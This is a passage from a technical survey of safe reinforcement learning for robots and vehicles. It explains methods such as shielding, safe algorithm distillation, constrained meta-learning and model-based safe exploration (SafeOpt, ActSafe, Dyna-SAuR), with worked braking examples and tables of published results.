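The agent commits the most safety violations in the first episodes and fewer in later ones. In SafeDarkRoom, it can find an obstacle only by stepping on it, so some of the evidence it needs to behave safely comes from violations. A limit of ten bumps may be acceptable for a slow robot with a soft cover, but it would be unacceptable for a car if every bump were a collision at 25 m/s.

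### Checking actions against the remaining budget

SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing forces it to choose an action that fits. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a separate check. Several networks estimate the future cost of each candidate action from the current state and history, and the shield uses the highest estimate. The margin of an action is

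$$b(a)=\text{remaining budget}-\text{predicted future cost of }a$$

The shield multiplies an action's weight by $e^{b(a)}$ if its margin $b(a)$ is negative, and otherwise leaves the weight unchanged. Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and three equally likely candidates have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 8. Their margins are 1, −1 and −3, and their new probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The agent still has a 29% chance of choosing an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. If every candidate exceeded the budget by the same amount, the shield would leave their probabilities unchanged.

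A stricter version rejects every action with a negative margin. Kwon and colleagues prefer the softer version because, under the stricter one, a small error in the cost estimate can determine whether an action is available. The two versions performed similarly in most environments.

Their theorem describes what happens to the margin after one step:

$$b_{t+1}\ge b_t-\Delta_t-L_Q\,\varepsilon$$

Here $b_t$ is the margin of the chosen action and $b_{t+1}$ is the best margin available at the next step. $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the cost estimate was too low, and $L_Q\varepsilon$ allows for errors in predicting the next state. If the two errors together reduce the margin by 0.05 at each step, they can reduce it by 10 units over 200 steps. The researchers state that the result is not a safety guarantee for the whole run, partly because the soft shield can choose an action with a negative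 margin.

They added the shield to SCARED and tested it in the same five types of environment:

| Environment | Mean reward, SCARED → with shield | Mean cost, SCARED → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |
| Point robot, from episode 3 | higher in early episodes | 4.00 → 2.99 |
| Car robot, from episode 2 | higher in early episodes | 2.95 → 2.37 |

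The shield was too cautious in HalfCheetah, where its predictions of the next state were also least accurate. With the point and car robots, it raised costs in the earliest episodes. In a separate test with different budgets, the average cost over all episodes was only 2% lower for the point robot and 1% lower for the car, so the higher early cost probably offset most of the later reductions.

The shield's formal objective permits this trade because it limits the average cost over all episodes, whereas SCARED limits the cost of each episode. In practice, the shielded agent kept its average within the budget except when the budget was close to zero, which is where a designer would set it to prevent serious harm.

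### Learning from a cautious teacher

*Algorithm distillation* trains a network to imitate a learning process. The training data are long histories in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm gradually improves at a task, and the network learns to predict the next action from everything that came before. On a new task, the network should improve in a similar way. The safe version, Safe AD, learns from histories of a safe-RL algorithm. In the SCARED experiments, Safe AD did fairly well in SafeDarkRoom, but in Ant its cost rose and its reward fell as the history grew.

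*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the safe-RL algorithm with a purpose-built teacher. In the grid world, the teacher explores more when it has more budget. With a full budget, it always tries an untested move if there is one at its position. With no budget left, it usually waits instead, but never more than twice in a row. It never repeats a move that had a cost. Once it has found the goal, it follows the shortest known path without observed costs.

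For the running robots, the teacher raises its speed about every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost. It then returns to the last speed without a cost and narrows down the hidden limit. The teacher therefore has to exceed the limit to find it. Each type of environment also needs its own search method and expert, so the approach takes more manual design than SCARED.

The researchers collected one set of histories with the maximum budget and another with random budgets. In the grid world, training on the maximum budget alone lowered Safe AD's final reward by 0.167 and raised its mean cost by about 0.8. A network can hardly learn to act on a small budget from histories that all start with a large one. In the other environments, varied budgets raised Safe AD's reward but sometimes raised its cost too.

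Their second addition, A-Lag, applies a price on cost during deployment. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the agent samples from

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained policy. The price $\lambda$ starts at zero. After each episode, it rises if the cost was over the budget and falls if it was under. The update in the grid world is the difference between cost and budget, divided by 15, with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and 1. If an episode costs 12 on a budget of 6, $\lambda$ rises to 0.4. If the next one costs 3, it falls to 0.2. The network's parameters do not change, although the price does.

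A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but a lower final reward in four. Kwon and colleagues also measured how often and by how much each method exceeded its budget, which mean cost alone can conceal:

| | Final reward | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 351 | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 286 | 18.4% | about 12 |
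| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 207 | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 219 | 15.8% | about 13 |

In Ant, A-Lag went over budget half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much. A designer who wants few violations would prefer A-Lag, while one who wants to avoid large ones might prefer Safe AD. The opposite holds in HalfCheetah.

Some of the improvement in Ant may not come from $\lambda$, because A-Lag already had a lower cost than Safe AD there without it. With $\lambda$ held at zero, A-Lag uses the same kind of policy as Safe AD, trained with the same objective, so variation between the three training runs may explain part of the difference. The researchers did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or the Q-barrier shield, and they used a larger grid and different budgets in some tasks, so we can't tell from the published numbers which method is safest.

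### The first actions after a change

Suppose the car reaches the slippery road in the middle of a drive, with only dry braking in its history. It takes ten friction readings per second and averages the last 100, so the dry readings take ten seconds to drop out of the average. At 25 m/s, the car covers its sight distance in 1.6 seconds. By then, 16 readings come from the slippery road and 84 from the dry one, which gives a friction estimate of 0.72 and an apparently safe speed of 23.8 m/s.

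An average of the last five readings would catch up in half a second but would be less accurate while the road stays the same. If each reading has an independent random error of about 0.1, the average of 100 readings is typically wrong by 0.01 and the average of five by about 0.045. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every reading is informative, even if the car has not braked hard.

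The error bound in a conformal shield could react sooner than the friction estimate. With 100 recorded errors and a failure rate of 2%, two large errors are enough to raise the basic bound, which would make the car more cautious even while its estimate was still wrong. But the car makes large errors only when it brakes hard, because its predictions for gentle driving are correct on both roads. If it first brakes hard for an obstacle 40 m away, the bound rises too late to help.

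Adaptive Shielding also does not apply the conformal bound during the first 100 steps of every episode, while it collects prediction errors. At ten steps per second, a car at 25 m/s would travel 250 m in that time.

An in-context network could learn to disregard its earlier history after a surprising result, instead of averaging old and new readings, if the task sometimes changed within its training histories. In SCARED and the two methods that followed it, the task stays the same throughout each history, so training does not teach the networks that old evidence can become outdated. If the obstacles in SafeDarkRoom moved after ten episodes, the agent would probably keep following a previously safe path.

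The remaining budget can help even when the agent misjudges the new conditions, because every cost reduces it, but this response may still be slow. If the Q-barrier shield has a budget of 10 and keeps predicting a future cost of 2, the margin becomes negative only after the agent has incurred a cost of more than 8. A-Lag responds even later because it changes its penalty on cost only between episodes.

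None of the four methods' main experiments covers a change within an episode:

| Method | Change in the main experiments | Limitation at the start of a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Shielding | New physical parameters at the start of each episode | No conformal error bound for the first 100 steps |
| SCARED | A new task, then the same task in every episode | No history of the new task |
| Q-barrier shield | A new task, then the same task in every episode | Higher early cost than SCARED for two robots |
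| A-Lag | A new task with an empty history, then the same task in every episode | Price on cost is zero in the first episode |

These experiments are closer to a case where someone has already recognised the change and cleared the old history. That would require a reliable change detector, and the agent would still be prone to violations in the first episodes of a new task. In every environment, A-Lag's violations were more frequent and larger in the first episode than afterwards.

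A user who suspects a change can give SCARED a smaller budget before any evidence of it reaches the network. For the car, a similar precaution is to return to 12.5 m/s whenever the surface may have changed, and to speed up again only after a test stop hard enough to show that the tyres have more grip.

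## Meta-learning policies that can be updated safely

In-context adaptation leaves the network's parameters fixed, so the agent can respond to a new road only in ways it learned during training. If none of these responses is good enough, the agent has to update its policy, and it drives on the real road with every intermediate version. Meta-learning can shorten this process by choosing a good initial policy.

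### Learning a starting point

The best-known method is *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It trains on many tasks. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the starting policy and $J_i$ the expected reward in task $i$. An *inner* update adapts the policy to one task by moving the parameters in the direction that raises its reward fastest:

$$\phi_i=\theta+\beta\,\nabla J_i(\theta)$$

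Here $\beta$ is the step size. An *outer* update then changes $\theta$ to raise the average reward that $M$ tasks yield *after* their inner updates:

$$\max_\theta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J_i(\phi_i)$$

The starting policy itself can be mediocre in every task, as long as a few updates make it good.

It can also be unsafe. Suppose the car's policy is a single number, its speed, and the car trains on the dry road ($\mu=0.8$) and the slippery road ($\mu=0.3$) equally often. The best speeds are 25.1 and 15.3 m/s. A natural starting point is halfway between them, at 20.2 m/s, because the car can reach either speed with an update of the same size. But on the slippery road the car needs 69 m to stop from 20.2 m/s, and it has to drive at that speed to collect the data for its first update.

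A cautious starting policy can become unsafe too. If the car starts at 15 m/s on the slippery road, it stops in time for every obstacle, so it measures a cost of zero. It earns more reward for faster trips, so the gradient points towards a higher speed. An update of 5 m/s would take it to 20 m/s, which is too fast to stop within 40 m. Subtracting a penalty for collisions from the reward would not prevent this, because the data contain no collisions.

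### Earlier attempts to make the updates safe

*MESA* (2021) adapts an estimate of risk before it adapts the policy. It uses recorded data from several training environments to learn to predict how likely an action is to lead to a violation, then adjusts this prediction with a small dataset from the new environment. While the agent learns there, a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high. *MESA* roughly halved violations compared with earlier algorithms in environments with unfamiliar dynamics. However, someone has to collect the small dataset before the risk estimate fits the new environment.

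*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) applies the cost limit in both the inner and the outer updates. Each update uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which chooses the policy with the largest predicted gain in reward among nearby policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update only reduces the cost. The outer update also has to calculate how each adapted policy depends on $\theta$, which is difficult when every inner update is itself an optimisation problem. Cho and Sun therefore approximate the inner problems with convex ones, whose solutions can be differentiated automatically. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) also adds constraints to MAML, along with a risk estimate shared by all tasks.

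Cho and Sun point out that averaging the updates from several tasks can produce a policy that violates the safety limits, because each task's update moves the parameters in a different direction. Their outer constraint still limits an average over tasks. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun guarantee that the adapted policy is safe but do not address the policies the agent tries while adapting.

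Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds for a method called Meta-SRL. Tasks arrive one at a time, and in each the agent runs the CRPO algorithm for $M$ steps. The meta-learner then adjusts the starting policy for the next task. In the simplest version of the result, where the best policy for each task becomes known afterwards, the average violation over $T$ tasks is at most of order

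$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^2}$$

$D$ measures how far the best policies for the tasks lie from a single starting policy, and is zero if those policies are all the same. The bound therefore improves as the agent sees more tasks and as the tasks become more alike.

This average counts a cost below the limit as a negative violation, so tasks that stay below the limit can offset violations in other tasks. The bound also applies only to the policy that CRPO returns at the end of each task.

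### Safe updates in a known task

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require every policy along the way to be safe. The starting policy must meet the limits in all tasks, and each update must produce another policy that meets them. With a single cost, the updated policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

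The *advantage* $A_r$ is the amount by which action $a$ improves on the policy's average reward in state $s$, and $A_c$ is the corresponding difference in cost. The weight $u$ on cost is recalculated for each task. A larger $\eta$ makes the update smaller.

For example, suppose the policy is equally likely to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and driving slowly has −1 and −0.5. With $u=3$ and $\eta=1$, the update lowers the probability of driving fast from 50% to 27%.

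Xu and Zhu prove that if the current policy is safe and the parameters are chosen properly, the updated policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The strict version of the guarantee compares the adapted policy with the best policy that keeps an extra distance from the safety limit, rather than with the best safe policy. A designer can get closer to the best safe policy by relaxing the limits on the starting policy, but the adapted policy may then exceed its own limits by a bounded amount. In simulated running and collision-avoidance tasks, *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the limits, up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing.

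Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the proof assumes the test task is known. This matters because the update depends on the advantages in that task. If the agent in the example estimated both cost advantages at half their true size and kept the same penalty weight, it would raise the probability of driving fast to 62%. Such errors are likely when the agent has made only a few trips on an unfamiliar road.

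### Covering the possible tasks

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the agent's task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, but not that the agent knows which task it faces. They measure safety by the expected discounted total of per-step values between −1 and 1. This total must not fall below zero, and any amount above zero is a safety margin.

Their training phase takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

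1. The algorithm draws a large number of tasks from the distribution.
2. It selects a *covering set*, a smaller group of tasks such that almost every drawn task lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. At each step it adds the task with the most neighbours not yet covered.
3. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each task in the covering set. These policies are the *candidates*.
4. It learns one fallback policy that is safe in every task in the set, with a margin of at least $\xi$.
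5. It records the reward and safety margin of each candidate in its own task, and those of the fallback in every task.

The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between their rewards, their constraints, their starting conditions or their transition probabilities. With $\varepsilon=0.0005$, a road where the car skids on 1% of stops and one where it skids on 1.1% are already too far apart to be neighbours. Such a small distance is necessary because differences build up over many steps. Between neighbouring tasks, the expected reward or margin of a policy can differ by as much as $L\varepsilon$, where

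$$L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 190 and the difference is at most 0.095.

The fallback is a robust policy whose uncertainty set consists of the training tasks. One way to find it is to repeatedly improve the policy on the task where it currently violates the limit most. Ni and Kamgarpour take this procedure from Xu and Zhu, and mention SPiDR as another possible way to obtain the policy.

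### Mixing in a candidate

In the new task, the agent selects the candidate with the highest recorded reward. This may well be the wrong policy; on a slippery road, for instance, the car's first candidate would be a policy for dry asphalt. The agent therefore runs a mixture of the candidate and the fallback. Before each episode, it picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$, which starts at zero, and the fallback otherwise. It follows the chosen policy until the episode ends.

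After each episode, the agent compares its average reward and average margin with the recorded predictions for the mixture. The candidate remains in use only if both averages differ from the predictions by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1)$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes since the weight last changed, $K$ the total number planned and $\delta$ a small failure probability. The square root allows for chance and shrinks as data accumulate. If either average is further away, the agent eliminates the candidate, selects the one with the next-highest reward and resets $\alpha$ to zero. If the candidate passes for long enough, the agent increases the weight.

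Take a discount factor of 0.9, a fallback margin of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.0005$. After the first round of episodes, in which only the fallback runs, the agent can be confident that the fallback's real margin is at least 0.404. It knows nothing yet about the candidate, whose value could be as low as −10. The mixture is certain to meet the constraint if

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.404-\alpha\times 10\ \ge\ 0$$

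This gives a first non-zero weight of 0.039, so the candidate runs in about 4% of episodes.

The constraint is soft, as it was for the car that sped on one trip in twenty, so nothing prevents harm in the individual episodes when the candidate policy runs.

### How the weight grows

Each round of episodes with the mixture also provides evidence about the candidate, which allows a larger weight:

$$\alpha_{m+1}=\frac{3v\,\alpha_m}{(2+\alpha_m)\,v+(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}$$

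Here $v$ is the recorded margin of the fallback. In the example, the weight rises from 0.039 to 0.048 and eventually approaches 0.62. It can't reach 1 because the recorded values may be slightly wrong for the new task. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the upper limit would be 0.92, but the covering set would need more tasks.

Ni and Kamgarpour describe the speed of this growth with a factor $C_l$. At each increase, the gap between $1/\alpha$ and its final value shrinks by

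$$C_l=\frac23+\frac{(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{3v}$$

which is 0.795 in the example. The formula in the main text of their paper lacks the $\varepsilon$, apparently because of a misprint. Without it, $C_l$ would be 257 and the second weight would fall to 0.00016. The appendix includes the $\varepsilon$, and the proof needs $C_l$ to be below 1.

The number of episodes in each round is a greater practical difficulty. The figures below are for $K$ = 10 million and $\delta$ = 0.001, with a candidate that only just meets the constraint:

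| Increases so far | Episodes that run the candidate | Episodes needed before the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78,000 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 85,000 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 94,000 |
| 10 | 21% | 130,000 |
| 20 | 52% | 340,000 |
| 33 | 61% | 510,000 |

The rounds grow longer because the mixture's margin shrinks as the candidate's share of it grows. In total, the rounds take more than nine million episodes. The constants come from a worst-case proof. A practical version would probably use smaller constants, but the proof would then no longer apply.

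### The number of samples and a matching lower bound

To come within $\kappa$ of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs a number of samples from the new task of order

$$\frac{\mathcal C}{\xi^{2}\,\kappa^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $\mathcal C$ is the smallest number of tasks that can cover almost the whole distribution. The best comparable result without a training phase has $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\mathcal C$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. In a grid of 49 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 96,000. If constants and logarithms are ignored, training helps when fewer than 96,000 tasks are enough to cover the distribution.

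Spacing training tasks closely is easy if they differ only in friction, but harder if they also differ in slope and load. If all three vary evenly over their ranges, halving the distance between neighbouring tasks multiplies the number of tasks by eight. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit for task distributions spread over many dimensions.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better on the hardest distributions, apart from logarithmic factors. In their construction, the agent moves through a tree with many branches, and the tasks differ only slightly, in one transition probability on a single branch. To find out which task it is in, the agent has to collect data from all the branches. The result holds even if the agent can sample any state and action it chooses. A thin margin therefore requires more samples whatever algorithm is used, although distributions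 whose tasks are easy to tell apart may need fewer.

### A test on a 7 × 7 grid

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal. Each entry into an unsafe square in the third or fifth column adds a cost of 10 before discounting, and the expected discounted cost must not exceed 1.5. One entry at the fifth step adds 5.9 to the discounted cost, so the limit would permit one such entry in about a quarter of episodes.

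The tasks differ only in noise, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. Noise levels come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. At low noise, the best route runs through the fourth column, between the unsafe squares. At high noise, it follows the edge of the grid, which is longer but safer.

The experiments compared the new algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and with two methods that have no training phase, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. All four methods started from the same fallback. Over ten test tasks, all four stayed within the limit, and the new algorithm had about 50% less regret than the best of the others.

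This is a favourable setting for the method. Any policy safe at a noise level of 0.5 is also safe at every lower level, so the researchers could obtain the fallback by solving a single task. They also knew the simulated model exactly and could compare tasks by a single number. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn faster than its competitors under these conditions, but not how well it would work on a robot with several unknown physical parameters.

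### Making uncertainty part of the state

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to limits on expected cost because they allow violations in individual states. They also argue that updating policy parameters is inefficient in complex control tasks and represents uncertainty about the task only indirectly. Their agent instead keeps a belief $b$, which gives each possible task a probability, and treats it as part of the state together with the physical state $x$. The *safety value* of an action is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible:

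$$Q(x,b,a)=g\sum_{o}P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V(x',b')$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if not, $o$ is the next observation, $x'$ and $b'$ are the resulting physical state and belief, and $V$ is the safety value of the best next action.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. Full braking has a safety value of 0.9 if the car's belief assigns a 90% probability to a dry road, but only 0.5 if that probability is 50%. The agent can use these values to reject actions and to constrain its policy during training. In complex tasks, a neural network estimates the belief from recent experience instead of computing it exactly.

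Repeatedly applying this equation may not lead to a unique solution, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the value becomes the probability of staying safe through an episode that has a 1% chance of ending after each step, which is a weaker requirement than staying safe forever. An agent with a 0.1% risk of failure at every step will eventually fail, so its original safety value is zero, but its discounted value is 91%.

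### When the new task breaks the assumptions

Li and colleagues assume that the new task comes from the training distribution, as do Ni and Kamgarpour. If the car trained only on roads with friction of at least 0.3, even its fallback could be unsafe on snow.

Ni and Kamgarpour's elimination test could detect this, because the fallback's measured margin would differ from the recorded one. But with the settings above, if the real margin were 0 instead of 1, the test would need about 6,000 episodes to eliminate the first candidate. Their algorithm also doesn't specify what to do after eliminating every candidate. They leave shifts in the task distribution to future work.

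The guarantee can fail even for a task from the right distribution, because it holds only with probability $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C$. For $\mathcal C=100$, this is 33% with $\delta=0.01$ and 93% with $\delta=0.001$. Using $\delta=0.001$ also requires about 48 million simulated tasks in the first round of training. The covering set may leave out a small share of tasks, most likely rare ones. If one road in 1,000 is icy, the set could omit icy roads even with $\delta=0.001$.

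The task must also stay the same while the agent learns, because the small initial weight protects the agent only from a candidate that is bad from the start. Suppose the candidate's weight has reached 52% when the road changes, and the candidate's value falls to −10, the lowest possible. The value of the mixture drops from 0.48 to −4.7. If the change came at the start of a round, the agent would eliminate the candidate after about 190 episodes. If the round already contained 100,000 episodes from the old road, those episodes would dilute the average and delay elimination until about 6,400 episodes after the change.

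*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) considers tasks that follow one another according to fixed probabilities. A second learning algorithm chooses the starting parameters for the next task. The method could help a car that drives on a different road each day, but a road that freezes during a task would still be a problem.

It may also be impossible for one policy to be safe in every task. In the braking example, driving slower is always safer, so a low enough speed is safe on every road. If the tasks also include a motorway with fast traffic close behind, driving at 12.5 m/s could cause a collision, and there may be no speed that is safe on both the motorway and a snowy side street.

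Even where a common policy exists, its margin may be small. The proof requires $(8L+18)\,\varepsilon\le\xi$, where $\xi$ is the margin. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.00065 for a margin of 1 and 0.000065 for a margin of 0.1, and the smaller value requires a much larger covering set. A designer could instead divide the tasks into groups, such as motorways and side streets, and train a separate fallback for each, but the car would then have to know which group it was in before it began to drive.

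## Updating a model of the environment during operation

Meta-learned policies depend on tasks designers prepared beforehand. A car could instead learn a model of the road while it drives and use it to decide which actions are safe. The model predicts the outcome of each action with an error bound, and the car takes the action only if every outcome within the bound is safe. Suppose the car can see 40 m ahead. If the model predicts a stopping distance of 33 m, give or take 5 m, the car may keep its speed. If the error could be 10 m, it has to slow down. As long as the road stays the same, more data narrow the bound and the car can drive faster.

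### Gaussian processes

Much of the theory uses *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. After $n$ observations, the process gives a mean $m_n(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ for every input $x$, and the bound on the unknown function $f$ is

$$m_n(x)-\beta_n\sigma_n(x)\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ m_n(x)+\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$$

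The standard deviation is small near inputs the agent has tried and large far from them. The factor $\beta_n$ sets how cautious the bounds are. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *well calibrated* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies within the bounds for every input and after every episode. This is a much stronger requirement than having a 95% interval contain the true value for a single prediction.

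To calculate a valid $\beta_n$, the designer has to know how smooth the function is. Designers usually assume an upper limit on its *norm*, which roughly measures how sharply the function varies compared with what the kernel leads one to expect. The data can't fully confirm this limit, because a function can look smooth at every input the agent has tried and still jump between them. For example, a car's deceleration could drop sharply when its wheels lock.

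### How a safe set grows

*SafeOpt*, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these bounds to tune the settings of a system through real trials. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe. As *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) explains, the algorithm then keeps track of three sets:

- The *safe set* contains the settings that meet every safety limit with high probability.
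- The *potential maximisers* are safe settings that might still turn out to give the highest reward.
- The *potential expanders* are safe settings whose trial might prove further settings safe.

SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain setting among the maximisers and expanders. Without the expanders, it could settle on the best setting in a small safe set and never find a better one outside it.

Suppose SafeOpt must choose the car's speed on a road with $\mu=0.5$ and keep the stopping distance below 40 m without knowing the braking formula. The designer assumes that driving 1 m/s faster never adds more than 8 m to this distance and that measurements are accurate to 1 m. At 15 m/s the car stops in 22.9 m, which leaves at least 16 m to spare after allowing for measurement error, so 17 m/s is also safe. After a trial at 17 m/s, SafeOpt can raise the speed to 18.2 m/s, and after the next trial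 to 18.8 m/s. The steps become smaller as the speed approaches 19.6 m/s, slightly below the true limit of 19.8 m/s.

The original algorithm expresses smoothness through a Lipschitz constant, such as the 8 m in this example. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses the limit on the norm instead, so the designer doesn't have to supply a Lipschitz constant as well. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a different error bound and proves safety at each iteration. It also requires an initial set of safe settings.

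*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) gradually expands the set of states in which an agent can operate safely. The agent starts with a policy that is safe only in a small *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the policy brings the system back to its target. For example, a lane-keeping policy might at first be reliable only within 20 cm of the centre of the lane. The agent collects data inside this region, improves its model of the dynamics and looks for a policy with a larger region. Lipschitz constants limit how far each expansion can go. With high probability, the estimated region lies inside the true one, so the agent should err only by underestimating where it is safe.

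Both methods have practical limits. According to As and colleagues, the 2017 method assumes access to a simulator, and methods in the SafeOpt family are hard to use for policies with more than a few parameters.

### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

ActSafe maintains a safe set of policies. It considers all models that fit the data and calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst of them, $P_n(\pi')$. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

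$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where $D$ is an upper bound on how much the cost can rise when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. For example, if the limit $d$ is 25 and a known policy costs at most 15, the agent can add any policy whose cost exceeds this one's by at most 10.

At first the agent ignores the task's reward and chooses the safe policies for which its model's predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to earning reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the final policy is close to the best one the agent could safely reach. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and an initial safe set. It also requires a very large number of episodes, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies that number by at least 64.

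Much less data was enough in small simulations. ActSafe explored with a Gaussian-process model for ten episodes in each of two tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, and incurred no safety cost in either. A version that used only the model's mean prediction was unsafe, as was an algorithm that explored without a safety constraint, but both achieved a higher final reward than ActSafe.

### Neural-network ensembles

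Gaussian processes become impractical for camera images and large datasets, so researchers often use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting values. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

However, disagreement measures how far the networks' predictions are from each other, not from the truth. Suppose seven networks learn from thousands of stops on a dry road, and all predict that one second of full braking will slow the car from 25 to about 17.2 m/s. On the slippery road, the real speed after one second is 22.1 m/s. The networks still agree almost perfectly, but their error is nearly 5 m/s. The same thing happened with simulators that shared an error. No theorem guarantees that the error will stay within a fixed multiple of the disagreement.

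Like SPiDR, the large-scale version of ActSafe adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost. The weight of this penalty is tuned, so the safety proof no longer applies. In simulated navigation from images, this version had far fewer violations than the competing methods and slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. For all methods, safety did not count during the first 200,000 steps, which made up 4% of the training data.

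### Treating uncertainty as a danger

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter to avoid failures and situations in which the model's predictions are uncertain. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, uses an ensemble of seven networks. It treats a state and action as *certain* if the uncertainty of the predicted next state is below a threshold.

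The filter has to keep the agent in *viable* states, from which some policy can avoid failure for a set number of steps with high probability. Avoiding failure states alone would not be enough, because a car that has not yet crashed may already be too close to an obstacle to stop.

Dyna-SAuR trains the filter by reinforcement learning inside the model, where failures do no harm. The filter earns 1 point for each step that stays safe and certain. If a step is unsafe or uncertain, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends. In each state, the filter draws a boundary through the space of possible actions and replaces any action on the wrong side with the nearest permitted one. For example, if pushes on a cart can range from −1 to 1, the filter might allow only those of at least 0.5. An additional penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

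The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It trains the ensemble on all the data collected so far.
2. It trains a new filter inside the ensemble's model.
3. It trains a new policy with the filter switched on and collects 40,000 steps in the real environment.

The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can permit more.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in two simulated environments, with ten training runs in each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without tilting the pole more than 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run. In the second, a two-legged robot with six motors had to walk without falling over or jumping too high. In both environments, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL and Infoprop-Dyna. It earned the most reward of the safe methods in the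 cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian in the walking task. Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism, earned more in both.

These counts exclude the initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot. The researchers collected these data without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller and replacing every second action with a random one. A real robot collecting them might fall many times before the count began. Recorded data from another source could replace this phase if they covered the possible actions densely.

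In the cart task, the ensemble's uncertainty was a good guide to the model's accuracy. The researchers checked five successive models from one training run on a grid of states, and wherever a model counted as certain, its one-step error was below 0.01. But the data and the test came from the same unchanging environment.

### When the environment drifts

In a fixed environment, a measurement stays valid. SafeOpt can therefore intersect each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so an interval can only narrow. The theoretical version of ActSafe also discards any model that has ever contradicted the data, and it never removes a policy from the safe set.

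Both rules become dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose SafeOpt has established that the car needs 28 to 32 m to stop from 17 m/s. If the tyres wear down and new trials suggest 31 to 37 m, SafeOpt intersects the two intervals and gets 31 to 32 m, which is very precise but may well be wrong. In ActSafe's theory, a policy that was safe on new tyres stays in the safe set when the tyres are worn.

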